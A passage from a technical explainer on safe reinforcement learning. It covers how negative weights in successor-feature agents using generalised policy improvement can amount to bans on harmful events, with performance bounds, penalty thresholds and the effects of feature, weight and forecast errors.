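Everything so far compares the agent with its base policies. Barreto and colleagues also proved a second theorem, which compares it with the best possible policy for the new task. Let $w$ be the weights of the new task, and suppose the agent learned an optimal policy for each of several training tasks with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. Let $\phi_{\max}$ be the greatest length that the feature vector can have on any step. If $Q^*$ is the value of the best policy, then

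$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \leq \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, so the bound is small if the agent has trained on a task with similar weights.

Suppose the rewards of the new task and a training task differ by at most $\delta$ at each step. Any policy's value on one task is then within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its value on the other. The value of the new task's best policy therefore drops by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ when it is used on the training task, where the trained policy is at least as good. The trained policy's value drops by at most the same amount when it is used on the new task. Its value on the new task is therefore within $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best policy's, and by the first theorem GPI does at least as well as the trained policy, apart from the error term. The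 difference $\delta$ is at most $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the two tasks' weights.

In the avoidance example, the agent has trained only on coffee, with weights (1, 0), and the new task has weights (1, −1). The distance between them is 1, so with $\gamma = 0.95$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and exact forecasts, the bound is $2/0.05 = 40$. The largest possible return is only 20. The worst possible policy, which picks up food on every step, has a return of −20, which is still within 40 of the best, so the bound doesn't exclude any policy.

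A larger penalty makes matters worse. The distance from (1, 0) to $(1, -\lambda)$ is $\lambda$, so the bound is $40\lambda$:

| Penalty | Bound on the shortfall | Largest possible gap between two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 400 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 20,020 |

For this library, the theorem is informative only at penalties below 1, where avoidance matters least. It also gives no useful cap on penalised events. Dividing a shortfall of $40\lambda$ by $\lambda$ allows 40 extra discounted events, twice as many as can occur, whereas the comparison with a harmless base policy gave a cap of 0.02.

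The bound is loose partly because it depends on the distance between weights, when only their ratio affects behaviour. A policy trained on (2, −2) is optimal for (1, −1), but the distance between the two is 1.41 and the bound is about 57. A designer can correct this by rescaling the training weights before measuring the distance. Rescaling doesn't tighten the bound for the coffee-seeker, because no positive multiple of (1, 0) is closer to (1, −1) than (1, 0) is.

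The rest comes from assuming that different weights require different behaviour. In the small grid, the five-step detour is the best route from the starting cell at every penalty above 0.17. An agent that learned the detour at a penalty of 1 therefore loses nothing when the penalty rises to 1,000, but the bound grows into the thousands.

For the same reason, guaranteed optimality is less demanding than this theorem suggests. Many weight vectors share the same best policy, and an environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so Alver and Precup's objection that there are infinitely many weight vectors is not decisive. Alegre and colleagues take advantage of this when they build convex coverage sets.

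In 2018, Barreto and colleagues generalised the bound by replacing the distance between weights with the largest difference in reward on any step. They also added a term for rewards that the features can't express. If a new task penalises breaking a vase by 1 and no feature records breakages, this term adds $2/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound, which is 40 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a similar three-part division of error into inference, reward and approximation for comparing zero-shot methods in general.

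All these results assume that the new task has the same dynamics as the training tasks. Nikulski and colleagues drop this assumption. Their bound reduces to the earlier one when the dynamics match, but becomes very large when the dynamics differ even slightly. For the task (1, −1) at $\gamma = 0.95$, if half a percentage point of probability moves from one outcome to another, one of the new terms alone is about 215, more than five times the largest possible gap between two policies. That term depends on the base policy whose training dynamics differ most from the new ones, because any policy in the library may determine the agent's action.

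Their agent did much better than such a bound would suggest. They tested it on a small grid with a rewarded exit, a penalised exit and a chance of slipping sideways, using combinations of slip probability and step penalty that it had not trained on. Given the correct weights and slip probability, it chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method that doesn't represent the dynamics separately. This measure weights all states equally, so a wrong move beside the penalised exit counts no more than one on the far side of the grid.

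## Can a large enough penalty amount to a ban?

Raising the penalty lowers the cap on penalised events towards zero, the count for a harmless base policy, but the cap never reaches zero. In a world without chance, a small enough cap can still rule out the event. A policy certain to trigger the event within ten steps has a penalised count of at least 0.63 at $\gamma = 0.95$, so an agent with a cap of 0.02 can't follow it. Several groups of researchers have proved similar results for optimal agents, showing that above some finite penalty the agent never triggers an event it could have avoided. The penalty required depends on the goals and on how long the harm takes to occur, and the results are weaker when outcomes involve chance.

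### Why a finite penalty can be enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that must never enter a set of failure states, such as a robot that must not fall over. The dynamics are deterministic, rewards are bounded, and the system can't leave the failure set once it is inside. The designer subtracts a penalty for entering it.

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of two cars approaching a pedestrian. One can still stop in time, but the other is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. No penalty can prevent that collision, so the results concern only states from which failure is still avoidable. Massiani and colleagues call the set of these states the *viability kernel*.

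They prove that some finite penalty is always large enough to keep every optimal policy inside the viability kernel if it starts there. These policies also earn as much reward as the best policy under a constraint never to fail. Any larger penalty has the same effect, because it lowers only the values of policies that fail. In the small grid, for example, the detour is the best route at every penalty above 0.17.

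For an optimal agent under these conditions, a large enough penalty therefore leads to the same behaviour as a hard ban. But Massiani and colleagues say the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and they expect designers to do best by staying close to it. A very large penalty can make an agent explore poorly while it learns and can cause numerical problems. An agent with successor features avoids the exploration problem if it learned its base policies before anyone set the penalty, but not if it trains a new policy on the penalised task.

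### How the delay sets the size

Thomas and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty for deterministic environments. They assume that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H^*$ steps, where $H^*$ is a delay unrelated to the penalised count $H$. Once in an unsafe state, the agent stays there forever and loses $C$ on every step.

The calculation compares the best unsafe course with the worst safe one. At best, an unsafe course earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ on each of the first $H^*$ steps and $-C$ on every step after that. At worst, a safe course earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ on every step. Both discounted totals contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels, so the safe course is still better if

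$$r_{\min} > \left(1-\gamma^{H^*}\right) r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the threshold is 0.67 for a delay of 10 steps and about 168 for a delay of 100. These figures look small compared with the penalties in earlier examples because the agent receives the penalty $C$ repeatedly. To have the same effect when applied once, a negative weight on a single event must exceed $C/(1-\gamma)$, or $20C$.

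The required weight is larger still if the agent can carry on collecting goals after the event, as it can after picking up food. The unsafe course may then earn $r_{\max}$ on every step, and the same comparison gives

$$\lambda > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H^*}}$$

| Longest delay | $C$, paid on every step | One payment, event ends all reward | One payment, agent carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
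| 1 step | 0.05 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 10 steps | 0.67 | 13 | 33 |
| 50 steps | 12 | 240 | 260 |
| 100 steps | 168 | 3,358 | 3,378 |

The last two columns always differ by 20, the most that the agent could earn after the event. This difference is most of the penalty when the delay is short, but only a small part of it when the delay is long, because the penalty then mainly has to offset discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the last figure in the table falls from 3,378 to about 273.

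Thomas and colleagues built an agent that learns a model of its environment, uses it to simulate short futures, and recalculates $C$ from the rewards it has seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth, a cheetah, had to keep its head off the ground. The agent earned rewards comparable to those of several existing safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. It still had some because it was learning how its body moved at the same time. The proof requires either the true dynamics or a model whose predictions always include the true outcome. The proof also assumes that the agent judges each action by the worst outcome its model allows. In the experiments, the agent averaged over several models instead, because judging by the worst one made it too cautious to explore.

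*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses a similar threshold for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It keeps the estimated values of unsafe actions, and of actions the data don't cover, below a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the largest and smallest rewards within the $H^*$ steps before the unsafe state, so a large reward elsewhere in the environment doesn't affect it.

### When actions have uncertain results

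*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) considers tasks that involve chance, have no discounting, and always end in either a safe or an unsafe state. It defines the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty on unsafe endings that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards are, as long as they stay within a given range. A policy counts as safe if no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state.

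The first version of their theorem gave an exact formula for the reward that an agent should receive on entering an unsafe state:

$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually end the episode. The *controllability* $C$ (unrelated to the $C$ of Thomas and colleagues) measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. It is 1 if one policy always ends safely and another never does, and close to 0 if the outcome depends almost entirely on chance.

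Over about $D$ steps, an unsafe course of action earns at most $R_{\max}$ per step and a safe one earns at least $R_{\min}$, so the unsafe course can be ahead by at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$. If switching to the safe course lowers the probability of an unsafe ending by only $C$, it reduces the expected penalty by only $C$ times the full penalty. The penalty therefore has to be $1/C$ times as large as the unsafe course's lead to offset it.

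The paper's example is a short chain of states. From the start, one action leads to a middle state and from there to the goal, and the other leads straight to an unsafe state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of −1, so reaching the goal gives a total of −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy is to go there at once, because the episode then ends after one step. The agent prefers the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is above 2. The formula gives the same threshold, with $D = 2$ and $C = 1$.

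The formula is no longer exact when the chain's transitions are random. Suppose each of the two actions has a 25% chance of producing the other's result, and the agent has a 25% chance of staying put when it tries to leave the middle state. The route through the middle then reduces the agent's reward by $1 + 1/0.75 \approx 2.33$ on average. Both actions lead to the same two results with different probabilities, so the agent favours the route to the goal at any penalty above 2.33. The formula gives 4, because $D$ is still 2 but $C$ has fallen to 0.5. A penalty of 3 would therefore be enough, although according to the first version of the theorem it would lead to unsafe behaviour.

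$C$ was also defined as the smallest difference between any two policies, so two different routes that were both perfectly safe from every state would make $C = 0$ and leave the formula undefined.

In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim only that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds that depend on $D$ and $C$. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every environment. Their practical algorithm uses a simpler rule, which became the focus of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026). The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. If the agent enters an unsafe state, its lowest estimate falls and the penalty grows.

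This rule was tested on a grid with lava, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. With a 25% chance that a random action replaced the chosen one, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones to slow learning. The learned penalty was a good compromise between safety and learning speed. As the chance of a random action rose, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer routes, but it also failed more often because it started next to the lava.

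In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a target among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The learned penalty led to a much lower failure rate than a standard algorithm or two algorithms that limit expected collisions, even with that limit set to zero. The robot still reached its targets but earned less reward, partly because it was rewarded for moving towards the target and its safer routes were less direct. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which penalties did better than one of these constrained algorithms. A well-chosen penalty can therefore work better in practice than a constraint that the algorithm enforces poorly.

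### A weight that is large enough for one task only

All these thresholds depend on the rewards for reaching goals, and with successor features those rewards change from task to task. With $D = 20$, $C = 1$ and a reward of −0.1 for an ordinary step, the Minmax formula gives $(-0.1 - 1) \times 20 = -22$ if the highest reward on any step is 1, for reaching a goal. If the goal is worth 10, the formula gives $(-0.1 - 10) \times 20 = -202$. A fixed weight of −50 on the unsafe event is therefore more than twice the penalty the formula gives for the first task, but only about a quarter of the penalty it gives for the second.

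The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work, so −50 might still be enough in the second task. It isn't enough if a passage contains six goals and ends in an unsafe state with no way back, and there is a safe exit at its entrance. If the goals are worth 1 each, going down the passage earns about $6 - 50 = -44$, so the agent takes the exit. If they are worth 10 each, going down it earns about $60 - 50 = 10$, so the agent goes in.

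A designer can handle this by recalculating the penalty for every task. If goals earn between 0 and $g$ per step, the threshold for an agent that carries on after the event is proportional to $g$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and a delay of up to 10 steps, the threshold is about $33g$, so a program could set the weight to $-34g$ for each task. If several kinds of goal can occur on the same step, $g$ has to be the sum of their weights. The designer also has to know the longest delay, which the successor features don't include.

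Penalties of this size can rule out several events at once, as long as the agent can avoid all of them together. A course that avoids both scratching a door and hitting a person still has a value of at least zero, while any course that leads to either event has a negative value. If the agent has to do one or the other, its choice depends on the relative size of the penalties. With equal weights, it would choose whichever event came later or let it reach more goals. A designer who wants to rule out both events must therefore still decide which is worse.

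### Optimal agents and agents that use GPI

The theorems concern optimal policies, and a GPI policy may not be optimal. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a person and will hit them on the third step unless the agent brakes on both of the first two. Each step without braking earns 0.01, and none of the base policies ever brakes. An optimal agent would brake twice at any penalty above about 0.02. A GPI agent compares these two forecasts on the first step:

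$$\text{brake, then drive on: } 0.01\gamma - \lambda\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{drive on: } 0.01 + 0.01\gamma - \lambda\gamma^2$$

The values of braking and driving on both include the collision, because the agent computes both values as if a base policy will take over and fail to brake on the second step. The penalty cancels out, and driving on is better by 0.01 whether $\lambda$ is 1 or a million. The agent therefore drives on, and by the second step it is too late to brake.

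The problem goes away if the library also contains a base policy that always brakes. The first forecast for braking then becomes "brake, then brake again", which has no collision and a value of 0. The agent brakes on both steps at any penalty above about 0.02, as an optimal agent would.

An argument that Thomas and colleagues use for agents with uncertain models shows that this works in general. If an agent's estimates never exceed the optimal values, it takes a safe action in any state where at least one action has an estimate as good as the value of the worst safe course. GPI's values meet the first condition when the forecasts are exact, since no base policy can do better than an optimal one. Suppose also that the environment is deterministic, the penalty is above the threshold, and in every state where the event is still avoidable, the agent has some action after which some base policy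 would avoid it for good. Taking that action and then following that policy is worth at least as much as the worst safe course, and every unsafe action is worth less under all the base policies. GPI therefore takes a safe action, which leads to another state where the event is still avoidable, and the same reasoning applies there.

Under these conditions a negative weight amounts to a ban, though the GPI policy may be far from optimal in other respects. For example, it might still stall in a corner. On a grid where the agent can stop at any time, a base policy that stands still satisfies the requirement about base policies. A vehicle at speed needs a base policy that brakes, and a drone needs one that lands or hovers.

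### Least likely does not mean impossible

In a stochastic environment, the most a penalty can do is minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, which is what Nangue Tasse and colleagues aim for. By their standard, if every policy has at least a 20% chance of ending in the lava, a policy with exactly 20% counts as safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* is stricter and requires "categorical, rather than high-probability, avoidance" of catastrophic states. If every available policy carries some risk, no penalty can achieve this, and neither can any other method that leaves the environment and the agent's options unchanged.

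The delivery robot from earlier stands still once the penalty exceeds about $219g$, and raising the penalty further does not change its remaining collision count of 0.002.

A designer who wants to make the unwanted outcome as unlikely as possible may also have to give up far more of the goal than they intended. Suppose that standing still had a collision count of 0.0049 instead, only 0.0001 below the longer route's 0.005. The longer route has a goal count of 0.656, so by the general rule for two policies the robot would keep delivering at penalties up to $6{,}560g$. Above that, it would stop delivering altogether to prevent one discounted collision in 10,000 trips.

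### A small count can hide a near-certain event

The Minmax results avoid a problem that discounting causes for successor features. Without discounting, and with episodes that end at the first unsafe state, the expected number of unsafe events equals the probability that one occurs. Discounting can make the two very different. In the deterministic setting of Massiani and colleagues, a policy's discounted risk is $\gamma$ raised to the power of the time until failure. This risk is zero only if the policy never fails, but it is very small if the failure is far off.

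At $\gamma = 0.95$, an event that is certain to happen on step 100 adds only about 0.006 to the penalised count, while a 1% chance of the same event on the next step adds 0.01. If an agent has to choose between the two at the start and can't change course later, it picks the certain event, even though that event is a hundred times as likely. A larger penalty doesn't change the choice, since it multiplies both counts by the same amount. If the discount factor is raised to $\gamma = 0.99$, the certain event adds about 0.37, and the agent accepts the 1% risk instead.

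The problem is much smaller if the agent can still change course. By step 90 the event is only ten steps away and has a count of about 0.6, so the agent will avoid it if it can. Discounting is dangerous when the decision that makes the harm unavoidable comes long before the harm itself, and $H^*$ measures this delay.

Small risks that recur have a similar effect. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of the event for as long as the agent runs. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the penalised count is $0.001/(1-0.95) = 0.02$, which is the cap that a penalty of 1,000 gave in the previous section. The probability that the event has happened at least once grows with time:

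| Steps | Probability of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A cap of 0.02 on the penalised count is therefore compatible with an event that almost certainly happens in the end.

For short tasks, the count limits the probability. If a task lasts at most $N$ steps, each event adds at least $\gamma^{N-1}$ to the count, so the probability of one or more events is at most $H/\gamma^{N-1}$. With $H = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is about 5% for a task of 20 steps. For 100 steps it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a count of 0.02 limits the probability to about 5% even over 100 steps, but the designer needs a larger penalty to guarantee that count because the higher $\gamma$ also gives distant goals more weight.

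### Why the penalty can't be infinite

If larger penalties never do harm in theory, a designer could make the penalty infinite instead of calculating a threshold. This works only if the agent can identify exactly which policies have a penalised count of zero. Any policy with a count above zero, however small, has a value of minus infinity, regardless of the reward it earns from goals.

For the delivery robot, the short route, the longer route and standing still all have a value of minus infinity, so GPI may pick the short route, which is ten times as dangerous as standing still. A finite penalty of $300g$ would have made the robot stand still. The car that can no longer stop has the same problem. Braking would make the impact less severe, but if every collision counts as infinitely bad, braking and accelerating have the same value.

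Forecast errors make such ties common even where the event is avoidable, because a neural network trained to predict counts will rarely output exactly zero. If it predicts 0.0001 for a harmless policy and 0.9 for one that leads straight into the hazard, an infinite penalty gives both a value of minus infinity, whereas a penalty of 1,000 gives them values of −0.1 and −900 before goal rewards are added. An exact forecast of zero would also cause trouble, because zero times infinity is undefined in standard computer arithmetic. The program would then need a special rule for the policies that the designer wants the agent to follow.

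Very large finite penalties cause a milder version of the same problem. Neural network training programs often store numbers with about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. If every available policy has a penalised count of about 1 and the penalty is 100 million, two policies whose task scores differ by 3 can have the same stored value, so the agent can't tell which is better at the task.

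## What happens when the features, weights or predictions are wrong?

Even a penalty of the right size works only if the agent's features record the event, its weights make the event negative and it predicts how often the event will happen. Many agents learn all three from data. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) gives a performance bound for such agents, with terms much like those in the earlier bounds. For avoidance, it matters a great deal which of the three is wrong, because experience corrects only some of the errors.

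### An event without its own feature

Weights can treat two events differently only if some feature does. Barreto and colleagues tested a case of this in their room of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The rewards of the base tasks served as the agent's features, so when they changed the base tasks they changed the features too. The new tasks were 1000, 0100, 0011 and 1100. The third task rewards the third and fourth object types equally, and none of the others rewards either type. Whatever weights the agent uses, the third and fourth types must therefore have the same value, and "collect the third type, avoid the fourth" can't be expressed. (The fourth task is the sum of the first two, so it doesn't help.)

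The agent fitted its weights to the rewards it received. If it picks up both types equally often, the best-fitting shared weight is the average of the two true ones:

| True weight, third type | True weight, fourth type | Fitted weight for both | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Ignores both |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Seeks both |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | Avoids both |

In the second row, the agent goes looking for an object that it should avoid.

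Barreto and colleagues compared the new base tasks with the standard four on several tasks that kept the rewards for the first two object types fixed and varied the rewards for the third and fourth. They measured reward per episode between 50 and 100 million steps of learning. The new base tasks hindered transfer in some cases but generally had no strong effect. This result is encouraging for total reward, since the agent can still earn plenty from the first two types, but it provides little evidence about avoidance because the comparison doesn't count the unwanted objects the agent picked up.

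A feature that covers both harmless and harmful cases is most dangerous when the harmful case is rare. Suppose one feature marks contact with any box. Touching an ordinary box gives a reward of 1, but one box in a hundred is fragile, and touching it gives −10. The fitted weight is $(99 - 10)/100 = 0.89$, so the agent seeks out all boxes, including fragile ones. If the reward for touching a fragile box drops to −100, the weight becomes −0.01 and the agent avoids every box. To touch ordinary boxes and avoid fragile ones, the agent needs a separate feature for fragile boxes. The base policies can stay as they are, but the agent has to learn a new entry of $\psi$ for each of them.

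An agent can also learn its features, but Barreto and colleagues found that learning features and successor features at the same time can be unstable. The successor features depend on the features, and the features depend on data the agent collects using its successor features. Using the base tasks' rewards as features avoids this loop, because the agent can learn each successor feature from real rewards. But an event that never affected the reward in any base task then has no feature of its own.

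A learned feature may also miss some events. If a detector misses half of all food pickups, the food entry of $\psi$ is half what it should be, and a penalty of 1 acts like a penalty of 0.5. Fitting the weight to rewards doesn't fix this, because the detected pickups still give a weight of −1, and the penalties for the missed pickups remain as error in the fit.

Even features that separate events can divide the world unhelpfully. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, used a simple world in which an agent can drag two shapes around. They divided each position coordinate into bins, made every bin a feature and trained one policy per bin. In a second version they rotated the coordinates first, so that each feature depended on a mixture of positions. GPI did significantly better on new tasks with the unrotated features.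 All the tasks rewarded reaching a place, so the experiment didn't test avoidance, but a penalty would have the same problem, because if the features mark diagonal strips of a room, no choice of weights penalises only the left-hand edge.

### A weight that the agent has to discover

If a designer supplies the weights, the agent can avoid food from its first step. If the agent has to infer them, it must first find out that food is bad. The 2018 algorithm updates its weights after every step by the rule

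$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - \phi \cdot w)\,\phi$$

The bracket is the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward its current weights predict. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move in response. The update is multiplied by the final $\phi$, so only the weights of features active on that step change. On a step without food, the food feature is 0, so the food weight stays the same.

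In the small grid from earlier, suppose the true food weight is −1, the agent already knows that the goal weight is 1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent's estimate of the food weight starts at 0, so it walks straight through the food. The first pickup lowers the estimate to −0.1 and the second lowers it to −0.19. The five-step detour is better than the direct path when the estimated penalty is above 0.17, so the agent takes the detour from then on. Its behaviour is now right, but its estimate of the penalty is less than a fifth of the true value and will stay there unless a random move lands the agent on food.

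The error matters if the layout changes so that the shortest detour takes twenty steps. That detour is worth taking only if the penalty is above 0.75, so the agent walks through the food again until its fourteenth pickup overall brings the weight to −0.77. If the agent had been given a weight of −1, it would have picked up no food in either layout, assuming that some base policy would complete the detours.

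A larger step size or an exact least-squares fit would speed up learning the weight. If rewards have no noise and food is the only active feature, one pickup is enough to find it. But the agent still has to experience the outcome once, which is acceptable for food and may not be for a fall down the stairs. Barreto and colleagues note that the agent's progress in learning the weights is almost imperceptible on the scale of the charts for their 2018 experiment. A few dozen early pickups among millions of steps would also be hard to see at that scale.

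Di Ventura and colleagues write the same regression as a fit to a dataset of transitions with known rewards. The agent doesn't have to collect this data itself; it could come from a simulator or from another agent's mistakes. The dataset must still include the event, and include it apart from other events. Suppose coffee and food always arrive together and the pair earns 0.5. The weights (1, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) both fit this perfectly. The update rule above, starting from zero, ends at (0.25, 0.25), so the agent treats food as mildly good.

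A designer could start the food weight at −1 instead of 0, so that the agent avoids food until it learns otherwise. But it might never learn otherwise, because it would have no pickups to learn from. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies how an agent should gather information about its task. Its approach is inspired by linear bandits, which are problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights. A common strategy is to favour options whose reward is uncertain. This is efficient when a bad outcome loses only a little reward, but if an untested feature marks a serious harm, the same strategy gives the agent a reason to trigger that feature.

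Even when the weight is supplied, the agent needs experience of food pickups, because it learns the food entries of $\psi$ from data. If no pickup occurred while it was learning them, those entries may be zero everywhere, and multiplying them by a negative weight then produces no penalty. But this experience can come from training, perhaps in simulation, before anyone objects to the agent picking up food.

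### Why the maximum picks out understated risks

Even when the features and weights are right, the forecasts can contain errors. The bound on the penalised count already includes a term for the largest possible error. Random errors also do systematic harm, even if each forecast is right on average, because GPI picks the highest value across all base policies and actions.

Call each pairing of a first action with a base policy an option. Suppose an agent has ten options with the same goal count and the same true penalised count, and its forecasts of the penalised count have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a negative weight, the option with the lowest forecast has the highest value, so GPI chooses it. The lowest of ten such errors is about −0.15 on average. At a penalty of 10, the agent therefore expects about 1.5 units of value that don't exist.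 The effect grows with the number of options:

| Options | Average understatement of the chosen option's count | Imaginary value at $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

Forecast errors do no harm when all the options are equally risky, but they can when one is safe. Suppose each of the ten options has a goal count of 1 and a true penalised count of 0.2, so that with $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$ it is worth $1 - 2 = -1$. The agent can also stand still, which it correctly values at 0. It should stand still, but it takes a risky option if any of the ten forecasts of the penalised count falls below 0.1. The probability of this is 82%, compared with 16% if there were only one risky option.

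A penalty of 100 reduces the 82% to 25%, but no penalty reduces it below about 21%. In that share of cases, at least one forecast is zero or less, so a larger penalty doesn't make that option look worse. A designer can replace negative forecasts with zero, since a count can't be negative. This stops the agent from treating the event as a bonus, but a forecast of zero still makes the risky option look better than standing still.

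Checking the choice against a second, independent set of forecasts helps more. Suppose the second set has errors of the same size, and the agent takes the chosen option only if it also scores higher than standing still under that set. Choosing with the first set favours options whose risk that set understates, but the second set has no such bias towards the chosen option. At a penalty of 10, the check reduces the probability of taking a risky option from 82% to about 13%.

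These figures depend on the errors being independent, which they often aren't. In the 2018 agent, one neural network with shared image-processing layers made the forecasts for all the policies. If an unusual scene makes every forecast too low by the same amount, taking the maximum adds no further error, but every risky option still looks better than it should, and comparing the network's forecasts with each other wouldn't reveal the problem.

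Some errors come from what the agent can't see. In that experiment, each image showed only part of the room. Barreto and colleagues say one image was not enough to determine the true state, so the network also kept a memory of earlier images and actions. If two situations still look identical with that memory, but stepping back hits an object in only one of them, the network can at best predict the average for both.

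An agent that only transfers old policies won't correct such mistakes. In the version of the 2018 algorithm without a new policy, the agent keeps adjusting its weights but doesn't update $\psi$. If it understates the risk in some state, it makes the same choice each time it returns there.

### Forecasts for a policy that nobody trained

So far, each forecast has described a policy that the agent had learned. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) proposed a network that takes a description $z$ of a policy as an extra input and outputs $\psi(s,a,z)$, the successor features of the policy that would be optimal for the weights $z$. A designer can then ask for the policy for (1, −1) even if the agent trained only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and GPI can take its maximum over any set of descriptions, whether or not the agent trained on them.

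The earlier bound on how far the policy can fall short of the optimum was useless for large penalties because it grew with the distance between the new weights and the nearest training task. Including the new weights in the set makes that distance zero, but Borsa and colleagues' bound still has an error term that grows with the penalty. That term now includes the error in the predictions for the untrained policy.

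The size of that error depends on how well the network generalises. Borsa and colleagues explain that using a neural network in this way assumes that values change smoothly from one task to the next. This is plausible between (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), but it is a much stronger assumption between a task that rewards food and one that penalises it, because the best policy may change from walking towards food to walking away.

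Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, identify this change of sign as a case where the forecasts could be badly wrong. Their remedy is to limit the values that the network may assign. For the task $w = (g, -\lambda)$, with training tasks that reward only coffee or only food, their theorem says that the best achievable value $Q^*$ satisfies

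$$\max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w \;\leq\; Q^*(s,a) \;\leq\; g\,\psi^{\text{coffee-seeker}}_{\text{coffee}}(s,a)$$

The lower limit holds because the best policy for the new task is at least as good as any trained policy. The upper limit holds because no policy can collect more discounted coffee than the optimal coffee-seeking policy, or a negative amount of food. Without retraining, *Constrained GPI* moves any estimate outside these limits to the nearer limit, then picks the action with the highest estimate as usual.

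Kim and colleagues tested it on an 11 by 11 grid with 20 objects of two or four types. They trained eight agents for a million steps on tasks that each rewarded one type, and tested them on every combination of weights of 1 and −1. Constrained GPI scored higher than ordinary GPI, whether the latter used the trained policies, the untrained policy for the new task, or both. The advantage also held on the subset of tasks with at least as many penalised types as wanted ones. They recorded how often the limits made a difference:

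| Object types | Highest values raised to the lower limit | Highest values cut to the upper limit | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 43.0% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 46.9% | 20.8% |

Nearly half of the highest values exceeded what the limits allow. This is direct evidence that such a network can greatly overestimate values on tasks it was not trained on, although the scores are again total rewards.

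When the network understates a risk, the resulting value is often still possible, so the limits don't rule it out. Suppose the agent in the small grid stands at (1,0), next to the food, with weights (1, −1). Stepping onto the food leads to coffee on the second step, so its true value is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. Going up and around the food is worth 0.729. If the network predicts no food when the agent steps onto the food, it values that action at 0.9. The upper limit is also 0.9, because it assumes that the agent can always avoid all food, so the limit doesn't correct the error and the agent steps onto the food.

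Kim and colleagues suggest an extension that would catch this mistake, in which the agent also learns the lowest value that any policy could have on each training task after a given action. For the food task, this is the least food that the agent can still collect. Once the agent steps onto the food, that minimum is 1, and the upper limit drops to −0.1. They also point out that if the forecasts for the training tasks are badly wrong, the limits will be too, and they suggest using several networks to estimate the uncertainty.

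### When the environment changes

If the environment changes after the agent has learned its successor features, the stored forecasts can be wrong even if they were exact before.

Suppose the horizontal-first coffee-seeker in the small grid has perfect forecasts, but the floor then becomes slippery at (2,1), the cell above the food. A move to the right from there now lands the agent on the food one time in ten. This move is the fourth step of the usual detour, so the detour's penalised count is now $0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.073$. With correct forecasts, GPI would switch to the top row at any penalty above about 1.7, taking two extra steps to avoid the slippery cell. But the stored count is still 0, so GPI keeps to the middle row however large the penalty is.

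Recalculating at every step doesn't help, because each calculation uses the same outdated forecasts. Learning the weights doesn't help either. When the agent slides onto the food, the food feature is 1 and the reward matches what the weights predict, so there is no error for the update rule to correct. To notice the change, the agent has to compare its forecasts of future food with the food it picks up.

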